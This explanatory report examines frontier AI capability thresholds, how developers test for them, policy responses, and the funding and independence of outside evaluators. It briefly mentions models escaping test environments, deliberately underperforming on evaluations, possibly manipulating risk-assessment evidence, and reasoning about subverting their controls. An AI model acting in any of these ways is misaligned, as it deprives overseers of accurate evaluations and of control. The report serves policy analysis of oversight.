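# Capability tripwires, the demand for AI evaluation, and the independence of the testers

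## What is a capability tripwire, and what must be measured for it to work?

A capability tripwire is a rule that requires an AI developer to take a step it chose in advance if tests show that its model has a certain dangerous ability. That step may be a new safeguard, a delay in release, or a halt to the model's training or further development. The level of ability that triggers the rule is called the capability threshold. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, wrote most of the tripwires now in force and publish them in documents called frontier safety frameworks.

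Two other kinds of rule address the same dangers. A limit on computing power caps the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. An inspector can calculate that number from the chips and the running time before the model exists, without finding out what the model can do. But the limit is a crude guide to ability, since two models trained with the same amount of computing can differ a good deal. A blanket ban forbids a whole class of development whatever the tests show. A tripwire allows development until a test result exceeds a set threshold, so its effectiveness depends on the quality of the test.

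The frameworks share a basic structure. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, compared the twelve that companies had published by December 2025. All twelve promised safeguards on deployment. Nine set capability thresholds, most often for help with biological weapons, for cyberattacks and for automated AI research. Nine gave conditions for stopping a deployment, and eight gave conditions for stopping development. The frameworks now have some legal backing, though developers still choose their own thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers their thresholds, and the European Union's code of practice asks for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

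### One threshold, from feared harm to required action

Work on a capability threshold, such as the ability to automate AI research, starts with a threat model, an account of how the ability could lead to severe harm. For this ability, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) warns that new capabilities and risks, including a loss of human control, may arrive faster than the company's oversight can find and contain them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that every other danger on its list could then develop very quickly. At OpenAI, staff write the threat model and the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, approves it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with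 a say in choosing the board.

A tripwire also needs a threshold, and OpenAI has two. A model reaches the "High" level if its effect, relative to 2024, equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches the "Critical" level if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it has cut the time needed to develop a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and sustained that for several months. OpenAI calls the speed-up a lagging indicator. A developer that waited for it would learn that it had crossed the threshold only after several months at five times the 2024 pace.

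Anthropic has one threshold, which can be crossed in two ways. Either its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or the company observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. Suppose that in an ordinary year training compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, so their product, known as effective compute, grows ninefold. At double the rate, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year (9 × 9), not 18-fold. If training compute still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one.

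Researchers must speed up by even more than that, because they also need computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling its pace takes nine times the labour. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, uses this reasoning to reach a range of four to nine in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). A threshold on researchers' productivity would therefore trip long before a threshold on overall progress. Anthropic's February 2026 wording could be read either way, but in April Anthropic (2026) specified overall progress on the policy's update page. In July it revised the threshold again to exclude cases where AI merely makes up for a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic acknowledges in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

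Somebody then has to find tasks that show whether a model is near the line. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, as distinct from what it tends to do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from the developers' industry body, describes three ways of using such tests. Testers can compare a new model with an older one already judged safe, test for a bottleneck skill that the harm requires, or simulate a large part of the feared scenario. The first method takes little effort but is of little use in the most important case, when a model beats all its predecessors.

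In one common test of AI research ability, evaluators give a model the code and data behind a published paper and ask it to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later, meaning they scored too near the top for it to distinguish strong models. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by the hours a skilled human would need. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, which METR put at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks.

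The LessWrong forum post *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* proposes a halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, roughly what a good researcher needs for a paper at a leading conference. This threshold is far more concrete than "superhuman research scientist", but two months is about 330 working hours, some twenty times the length at which METR's tasks were ceasing to give reliable measurements. By November 2026, METR had acknowledged the problem in the title of an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

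The developers choose the tasks. OpenAI's staff build or adopt automated tests and set an "indicative threshold" for each in advance, a score that suggests the model may have reached the actual capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group can then ask for a "deep dive", such as a study with human experts or an outside assessment. Anthropic gave up prespecified tests in October 2024. It said they could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Both reasons are fair, but outsiders can no longer check a result against a pass mark written down before the test.

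A low score is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability unless the testers tried hard to elicit it. Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, extra computing time or further training. OpenAI's staff are to test with the highest settings, the best available software around the model, and a version of the model that rarely refuses. OpenAI still treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. The developer decides how much effort is enough, and that effort can fall short. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step. Of the nine frameworks with thresholds in METR's comparison, two, from Magic and xAI, had no commitment to full elicitation.

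Scoring a tripwire for AI research takes judgment. The feared scenario would play out in the developer's own daily work, so once the task-based tests saturate, the best evidence lies inside the company. In 2026 a METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's benchmark results, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Its main estimate was that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Anthropic's threshold is 2, so the choice of statistical method can put the company on either side of it. Developers normally make that choice themselves. OpenAI's results go into an internal Capabilities Report,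 and Anthropic's own experts draft its Risk Report.

Company leaders make the final decision. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reads the Capabilities Report, considers the scores alongside everything else it knows, and recommends safeguards. Management can accept or reject that recommendation, with oversight from a board committee. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination, then inform the board and the trust. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers pose the same risks anyway.

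The last part of a tripwire is the action it triggers. Most thresholds in force require safeguards before they require a halt. OpenAI's High level for self-improvement requires only stronger security controls. The Critical level is the exception, and it's among the strictest clauses any developer has published. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". Critical models also need safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release them. As written, the clause lets OpenAI end the halt by specifying the safeguards itself. According to the LessWrong post, the framework never defines the Critical standard. The clause may also change, since OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*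 (2026).

Anthropic has moved away from automatic halts. Its early policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research organisation GovAI. Since February 2026, crossing the automated-research threshold has called for ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, checks on the models' behaviour and outside review of the company's risk reports. Anthropic promises to delay development if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong case for safety, and its own protections fall short of theirs. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds. Anthropic can still choose to pause at any time,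 but because that pause is optional, it does not count as a tripwire.

### Crossed, not crossed, cannot be ruled out

A test can lead to a verdict of "not crossed", "unsure" or "crossed", and 2026 supplied cases of each. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. That is a verdict of "not crossed", though METR later thought it plausible that the July models had already passed the company's early warning threshold. By early November Anthropic was less sure, and wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra compared METR's findings with the policy's wording and thought the company seemed to have already crossed the threshold.

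A dangerous capability "cannot be ruled out" when tests fail to show that a model is safely below the threshold. OpenAI used almost those words about critical cyber capabilities when it first assessed its Astra model. By 1 September, it had run more evaluations and concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the model as the first to do so.

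The rules seldom specify what a company must do when tests leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's panel may order more research, and the company will start work on safeguards if a model looks likely to cross, but neither step amounts to treating the model as though it had crossed. Anthropic's 2024 rules instead required the company to make the case that a model was far enough from the threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but wrote that ruling out that it had was "becoming increasingly difficult" to do with confidence and took more subjective judgment than it liked.

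The right choice for a developer in that position depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let p be the probability that the model is over the line, F the harm from a false alarm, and M the harm from a missed crossing. Treating the model as over the line has the lower expected harm whenever p is greater than F/(F + M). If a missed crossing is nineteen times as bad as a false alarm, any probability above 5% is enough. Nobody knows F or M precisely, but the formula shows why a lack of proof that the model crossed the line is a poor reason to carry on.

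A false alarm wastes money and time, delays useful work and gives rivals an advantage. Anthropic argues that it can also make the world less safe, if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue to lead. A missed crossing means that a dangerous model operates without the protections meant for it. If the capability is AI research, the damage can begin before release, because the model is already in use inside the company. A missed crossing can also compromise later tests. Anthropic notes in its policy that by this stage AI systems may be doing much of the analysis behind the risk assessment, and may be able to manipulate the evidence. The developer decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, but the two errors affect it differently. It bears the expense of a false alarm immediately, while much of the harm from a missed crossing would fall on everyone else.

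### Who does the testing

That is the main argument for bringing in third-party evaluators, organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its safety claims. With the developer's own staff, they make four kinds of tester:

- The developer's own team runs the routine evaluations and has the fullest access to the model.
- Non-profits, such as METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio, test models and study risks as a public-interest mission.
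- Commercial firms, such as the security company Irregular, sell testing as a service.
- Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models on behalf of the state.

Developers mostly decide where outsiders test their models. OpenAI's framework provides for independent evaluation if the company decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing, but only "when available and feasible". The LessWrong post lists outside testers for OpenAI's work on biology, cybersecurity and models that deliberately underperform in tests, but none for self-improvement. Anthropic must obtain an outside review if it concludes that a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version of its risk report omits too much for a reader to judge the conclusions. The trust can also demand a review at any time.

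## Why do tripwires create demand for evaluation, and would a blanket ban?

A tripwire is a conditional rule, so applying it requires finding out whether its condition has been met. OpenAI tracks three dangers (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement) and sets a High and a Critical threshold for each, six thresholds in all. If it made four major models in a year and assessed each one twice, during training and again before release, it would face 48 judgments (6 × 4 × 2). Many would be easy, because a model far below High needs no separate test for Critical. The rest require tests on which the strongest models do not already score near the maximum, and the developer has to keep replacing those tests as models improve.

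The wording of a threshold also affects what research the testers have to do. METR's comparison of frameworks quotes OpenAI's High threshold for biology as "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, relative to the tools available in 2021. The word "counterfactual" implies a comparison. The most direct test would give some novices the model and others only the older tools, then compare how well the two groups did on a harmless task resembling the dangerous one. That is slow and expensive, so developers also use proxies. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic combined novice trials with tests of how well the model could automate work on acquiring a pathogen, and with LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions. Working out what a LAB-Bench score implies about a novice in a laboratory is itself a research problem.

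Developers sometimes set a threshold before any test for it exists. Magic, a company that builds coding models, published "illustrative" capability levels for four dangers and promised to develop detailed evaluations, with expert advice, before deploying frontier coding models.

METR's comparison offers rough evidence that thresholds and testing go together. Of the nine frameworks with capability thresholds, eight specify when or how often the company must run evaluations. Of the three without thresholds, from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, only Naver's sets a schedule, and none commits the company to full elicitation, whereas most of the nine do. But twelve companies is a small sample, and a company worried enough to write down thresholds might well have tested its models anyway.

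A developer can meet all of this need with its own staff, so a threshold doesn't necessarily create work for outside testers. It is also hard for outsiders to enter the market. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, explains that building an evaluation can take a model of the risk, a set of questions, a method of elicitation and criteria for judging the results, along with subject experts and sometimes classified data. The paper discusses twelve measures that governments could take to build a market, including accrediting testers and brokering their access to developers. Governments would have little reason to take these measures if thresholds alone produced an independent testing industry.

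### From an informal pilot to a White House accord

Outside testing of frontier models began before the tripwires. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR. The team looked for signs that the model could seek power or act on its own, but there was no threshold for the model to cross. The team could not train the model further, never had the version that OpenAI released, and worked under a non-disclosure agreement. METR later clarified that neither this work nor its early tests of Claude should be described as an audit. Both were informal pilots or research collaborations, with no formal expectation that the findings would affect the decision to deploy.

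The thresholds came a few months later, in frontier safety policies. METR introduced the idea of these policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September, calling it a "responsible scaling policy". At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published one. Governments then began to write similar duties into codes and statutes.

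| Measure | Testing it calls for | Role of outside testers |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 (voluntary) | Companies set thresholds for intolerable risk and assess their models against them | Companies consider outside results "as appropriate" |
| EU code of practice, 2025 (voluntary, but a route to complying with the binding AI Act) | Measurable risk tiers, at least one of which the model has not reached, and evaluations of each systemic risk | Independent external evaluators, with exceptions |
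| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A published framework that covers how the developer defines and assesses thresholds | Developers disclose how far they involved outsiders |
| New York's RAISE Act, in effect from January 2027 | A published safety framework from developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | No general duty to hire an outside auditor |
| White House accord, September 2026 (voluntary) | Monitoring of models' capabilities and alignment, and checks that the controls work | An independent external auditor or evaluator |

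The EU code builds in the strongest demand for new tests. It requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, so a developer whose model reaches the top tier must define a higher one and then needs a way to measure it. The code excuses a developer from using outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searches early and finds nobody qualified. A shortage of qualified testers can therefore reduce the independent testing that the code secures.

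The American state laws leave more to the developer. SB 53 sets no capability threshold of its own, so a vague developer's framework leads to less testing than a precise one. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires developers to hire an outside auditor. Illinois was the first state to require this, with annual audits starting in 2028.

The White House accord is newer and looser. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump signed it on 29 September with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI and Anthropic, and with OpenAI's president. It has four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The text leaves room for later legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify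 these steps" (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

The original accord had no dates. In December the companies agreed to hire their external auditors by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards for the controls in place by the end of January 2027. But there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, a month before the standards were due.

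The accord also doesn't define an auditor's qualifications or independence, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in a stricter definition, but the gap is real. An expert in financial controls might be able to check whether a monitoring team does its job without knowing how to elicit a model's ability in virology.

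### How much of the demand comes from thresholds

The accord is evidence that capability thresholds don't create all the demand for outside testing. It contains no such threshold, and its auditors are to judge the company's controls rather than measure what a model can do. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, traces the accord to a run of cybersecurity incidents and to developers' own calls to slow down. Mascellino likewise links its clause on hacking to cases in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI escaped their test environments. OpenAI had announced four weeks earlier that Astra was over its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which may have added to the alarm, but such incidents would have frightened people even without a framework to classify them.

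Earlier in September, before the accord, several company leaders, including the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had called for frontier companies to let outside evaluators work inside them. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, responded by urging every frontier developer to do so.

Marketing is an older source of demand. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that parts of today's evaluation system grew out of efforts to advertise new models by their coding and mathematics scores. Eric Syphard, head of AI at Booz Allen, a contractor that evaluates AI systems for its clients, told Curi that such tests take a "performance-only view of the world". They often don't measure how often a model writes insecure code or how much its answers vary with the prompt.

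Customers buy a different kind of test. Desai argues that a company choosing an AI supplier wants to know which safeguards an assessor examined and what the assessor left out. Her example is a new service for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The service combines SOC 2, an established examination of a firm's controls, with AIUC-1, a certification that includes technical tests repeated every quarter. It can grow as long as businesses buy agents, whatever happens to capability thresholds.

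Governments want information too, and some have set up institutes to get it. METR listed the factors that would determine whether it expanded its third-party testing. Government mandates for access were near the top, followed by governments' willingness to work with outsiders and companies' willingness to give them access, but the list did not include company thresholds.

Thresholds seem to explain what evaluators measure, and when, better than they explain why evaluators exist. If the frameworks disappeared, the coding and mathematics benchmarks would continue, and so would the checks on agents. But hardly any customers would pay for a trial of whether novices can make a pathogen, or for an estimate of how much AI has accelerated AI research. Governments would fund some of that work for their own reasons, but developers would have less reason to schedule it for every major model or to let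 outsiders see the internal evidence. METR's 2026 study at Anthropic estimated almost the same quantity that Anthropic's policy names, which shows how far a threshold can influence what researchers study.

### METR's part in designing the rules

METR says it prototyped the approach in which a developer scales its safeguards to measured capabilities, and many developers then adopted policies based on that approach. Because METR itself measures capabilities, the kind of rule it helped design increased the need for the kind of work it does.

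The argument that this was a conflict of interest doesn't require anyone to have acted in bad faith. METR relies on donations and takes no funding from AI companies, so its direct financial gain was small, though it uses free computing credits from developers and earns a little from advising the European AI Office on how to assess loss-of-control risks. It stood to gain access, influence and interesting work. People who are good at measurement have a reason to prefer rules that depend on measurement to a cap on computing power or a ban, and to be slow to admit when their tests can't support those rules. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives already regard the existing testing groups as too close to the companies.

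METR's conduct is evidence against the more cynical version of this argument. It wrote that its main aim was the science of evaluation, that it did not need to become an auditor to succeed, that it wanted protocols that governments, developers and other testers could use, and that it would be happy to see others enter the field. It also made a point of denying that it had audited GPT-4, which an organisation seeking business would be unlikely to do. The frameworks that developers adopted leave most of the testing to the developers, so they would be a poor way to win contracts. METR has also publicly reported that its measurements are getting less reliable for frontier models.

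Its involvement also had a practical reason, which was that few people in 2023 knew how to test whether a model could act autonomously. A threshold written without those people could easily have been impossible to measure, and many thresholds were vague even with their help.

METR had a conflict of interest, if that means any tie that could bias a judgment, whether or not it does. The conflict came more from access and careers than from money. The evidence that it distorted METR's findings is weak. A preference for measurable rules would be much harder to detect, because its effect would be that METR never developed the alternatives. The same caution applies to Desai's call for accredited assessors and to the open letter in which evaluators asked every company to admit more evaluators. Both proposals may be right, but they would also create more work for the people making them.

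### What a ban would still have to measure

A blanket ban on training more capable models would leave far fewer new models to test. Existing models would still need some testing, because better tools and prompts can make a model more capable without further training. How much other evaluation remained would depend on what the ban prohibited and the conditions for lifting it.

A ban on physical construction needs the least evaluation. A March 2026 draft bill by the Senate Legislative Counsel (2026), the office that drafts legislation for US senators, contains a moratorium on building new AI data centres. Inspectors could enforce it by checking building sites and power connections, without knowing what any model can do.

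The draft also quotes two calls for restraint, which would require different evidence. A 2023 open letter asked developers to verifiably stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. If the pause had a fixed term, it would end on a set date, but somebody would still have to decide whether a new system was more powerful than GPT-4, based on either the computing power used to train it or tests. A later call, backed by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, sought a prohibition on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Capability tests could contribute little to that consensus. It would need research on whether people can keep a very capable system under control, which is harder to demonstrate.

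In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar instead proposed a ban that defines its target by capability. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first definition also covers a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" such abilities. Testing a model only in its released form would therefore not settle whether it meets that definition. A tester would also have to try modifying the model, so applying the legal definition involves elicitation.

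The bill would ban systems well short of superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece, explains that the bill lists six "precursor" characteristics that could lead to superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. OpenAI and Anthropic use much the same capability as a threshold, but under the bill Congress would choose the threshold and prohibit systems that cross it, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison.

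Such a law could create more demand for testing than a voluntary framework does. It sets no number for "greatly", and Reason notes that people could dispute whether the doubling METR estimated at Anthropic would qualify. The criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, so a developer that suspected its model had a listed trait could not safely avoid them by declining to test for it. The sponsors also want a new federal agency to monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities throughout their life. Advanced development would stay paused until a regulator was operating and had set up rules and model reviews. Government-appointed testers would then take over much of the evaluation from testers invited by developers.

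If Reason's main objection is right, testing would shift from the leading models to older and smaller ones. The bill's sponsors said in their press release that current models can automate research to build smarter AI. If that is correct, the leading models would already be illegal under the bill, and nobody would need a delicate measurement to show it. Older and smaller models would be harder to judge, and their owners would want evidence that the models had none of the six traits. Developers face the same difficulty in proving an absence when they cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold.

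Supporters have also claimed that tripwires reward safety research in a way that a ban does not. When Anthropic announced its first policy in 2023, it argued that a company forced to pause by its own rule would have a direct incentive to solve the safety problem, because doing so would let it resume. Within its limits, this argument is sound. A permanent ban gives companies no such incentive. Under a ban that ends by general agreement, a company that funded the decisive research would share the reward, because its competitors could resume too.

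The opposing argument is that the conditions a company must meet to continue may be too weak. Siméon Campos, founder of the French non-profit SaferAI, objected in 2023 that responsible scaling policies never set an acceptable level of risk. If he is right, a company can earn permission to continue by meeting conditions it wrote itself, even when the remaining danger is too high. Under the prohibition that Hinton and Bengio supported, it would have to persuade scientists in general. Safety research would therefore still have a purpose under a ban, but it would have to satisfy a more demanding audience.

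The incentive also depends on the company believing that the halt will happen. When Anthropic dropped its automatic pause, it removed much of the incentive it had described in 2023. OpenAI's Critical clause allows a halt to end once safeguards have only been specified, so the company's first incentive is to produce a good plan rather than a working solution.

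## Who tests frontier models, and who pays them?

Developers pay for most testing of frontier models, because their own staff do most of it. Outside testers get their money from donations, venture capital, sales or taxes. METR took no fee from Anthropic for its 2026 study, and Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is taking none from OpenAI for an assessment due to begin in early December. Anyone looking for sources of bias therefore has to consider free computing, donors' shareholdings, job offers and friendships as well as fees.

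The table compares six of the main testers. The details for the first three come from METR's account of its funding, Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, and an announcement by Apollo Research (2026), which studies whether models scheme against their developers.

| Tester | Legal form | Where the money comes from | Published scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Non-profit | Foundations, individual donors, the UK AI Security Institute, a small European AI Office contract | About $17 million from one 2024 grant |
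| Transluce | Non-profit | Donations, including 38% of 2025 revenue from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI | No paid evaluations as of November 2026 |
| Apollo Research | For-profit public benefit corporation since January 2026 | Venture investors, a product business, some philanthropy | Six staff working inside OpenAI for four months |
| Goodfire | Company | Venture investors, including Anthropic | $50 million funding round in April 2025 |
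| UK AI Security Institute | Government body | Taxes | £100 million for its predecessor in 2023 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Government body | Taxes | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024, under its earlier name |

METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists who give jointly. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, the group raised about $38 million for a collaboration between METR and the research institute RAND, including $17 million for METR. That doesn't go far in this labour market. METR lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, besides its leadership and policy teams. At an assumed $400,000 a year each, those 32 people would use up the $17 million in about sixteen months. In an earlier appeal for donations, METR said it had to hire people who might otherwise work at AI companies,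 where pay was "skyrocketing".

At the time of that appeal, METR was willing to take gifts from AI company employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses any donation made or directed by an employee of a frontier AI company.

Transluce accepts donations from employees of AI developers and publishes the totals. Anthropic employees gave it 32% of its 2025 revenue from their personal holdings, and OpenAI employees gave another 6%, all without conditions. The companies gave it nothing. If the Anthropic employees had stopped giving, Transluce's other income would have had to grow by 47% to replace their donations (32 ÷ 68). These percentages may understate how much of its money was originally earned at these companies, because Transluce counts only donors who worked for a developer when they gave. The 32% would not include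 a former Anthropic employee who donated the proceeds from selling Anthropic stock.

Apollo Research used to operate under a charitable sponsor, but became a company because it expected demand for its research and evaluations to outgrow what a non-profit could supply. Its investors, led by the venture firm 50Y, are paying for a team that builds tools to monitor AI agents, while philanthropy still supports its governance and some of its research. To protect its purpose, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Apollo will reserve a second seat if the board grows to six. Mission directors would hold a third of the seats in either case, so the other directors could outvote them.

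A tester's legal form doesn't reliably show who pays it. A non-profit such as the biosecurity group SecureBio can charge developers for its work, and Transluce's policy explicitly allows Transluce to do so if it discloses the payment. A large consultancy would have a different conflict of interest if it tested models that it also helps to sell. Accenture, for example, announced partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2025 to bring their models to corporate clients.

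### Fees and free computing

A tester paid by a developer is more likely to be swayed by the hope of another contract than by an outright payment for a particular verdict. It might leave an awkward question out of the plan, stop trying to elicit capabilities once the result looks respectable, or describe a worrying finding in mild language. But the developer also has a reason to avoid an obviously lenient tester, because a tester that nobody believes can't build trust in the developer's evaluations. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it invites outside experts partly to foster that trust.

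Apollo's plans to sell monitoring products complicate its independence. It wants its first monitoring customers to be companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents, and OpenAI is such a company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that the firm's team at OpenAI will examine, among other things, whether anyone could detect a model's reasoning about subverting its controls. A harsh report could lose Apollo a customer, but a finding that such reasoning is hard to detect would also be good publicity for its monitors. Apollo has also worked with OpenAI on stress tests of the company's training against scheming. It will now assess whether OpenAI's training gives models an incentive to subvert their controls, so it may review methods that it helped to develop.

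Developers also give testers things other than money. METR uses companies' models for free, through what it calls "significant free tokens", for evaluations, research and engineering. In its Anthropic study, it used the tokens mostly to analyse data. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic also supplied the METR team with equipment and workspace. OpenAI is making a similar arrangement with Transluce, covering computing costs, devices and temporary desks, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

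Free computing is easy to defend when the tester uses it to test the donor's own model. Without it, a charity would have to pay the company it was assessing, and might cut costs by giving the model fewer attempts at each task, which would make the model look less capable than it is. Several developers also give METR free computing for its general research, which is harder to defend. A developer could withdraw it after a critical report, and METR would then have to pay for work unrelated to that report. METR's ban on gifts from companies and their employees covers cash but not this subsidy.

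The clearest documented failure involved a mathematics benchmark. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published FrontierMath, a collection of very hard, mostly private problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support the same day in a revised version of its paper. The following month, Epoch said that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them. OpenAI could also see the questions and solutions, except for a set that Epoch held back.

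Epoch's contract with OpenAI had stopped it from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3, so some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know of OpenAI's role. Epoch accepted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. OpenAI had promised, though only verbally, not to train its models on the material.

No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke that promise, but its money had bought it access to most of the exam and several weeks in which readers had no reason to ask about that access. Epoch later published a less flattering result, from its April 2025 test of the released version of o3, which solved about 10% of the problems. The two figures came from different versions of the model, with different amounts of computing and different sets of problems, so the gap doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated. Epoch's decision to publish the lower figure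 is some evidence against the idea that it would publish only what its funder wanted to hear.

### Donors and investors with a stake

Evaluators that refuse money from AI companies can still receive it from those companies' shareholders. This is the central criticism in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) by Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who has been tracing the funding of AI research. He looked at the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the open letter on embedded evaluators. He found that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, that the charities fund evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of these links involve effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors have paid for much of AI safety research.

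METR thanks two organisations linked to early Anthropic investors, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences, for their support. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the main funder behind the first, and Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, co-founded the second. When Anthropic announced its first funding round in May 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor and Schmidt as a participant. The announcement doesn't establish what either man owns today, and Bak-Coleman acknowledges that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. But under its rule, METR would turn away a $500 gift from a junior Anthropic engineer while allowing a large one from an early investor in the company.

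A donor who owns shares in a developer could lose more from a damaging report than it gives the evaluator. Suppose the donor holds $1 billion of the shares and gives the evaluator $5 million. If the report cut the value of the shares by 2%, the donor would lose $20 million, four times the gift. An evaluator who wants the grant renewed can work this out without being told, though losing one funder would matter less to an evaluator that has many, such as METR.

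It is less obvious which results such donors would want. Many fund evaluators because they think advanced AI could be catastrophic, so they may welcome an alarming result more than a reassuring one. Bak-Coleman worries that the network makes evaluators look too close to the companies they judge. Some critics in Washington dislike the same network because they associate effective altruism with exaggerated fears about AI. Both suspicions can't be right about the same finding, but an evaluator could be too alarmed about AI in general and too lenient with the company it knows best.

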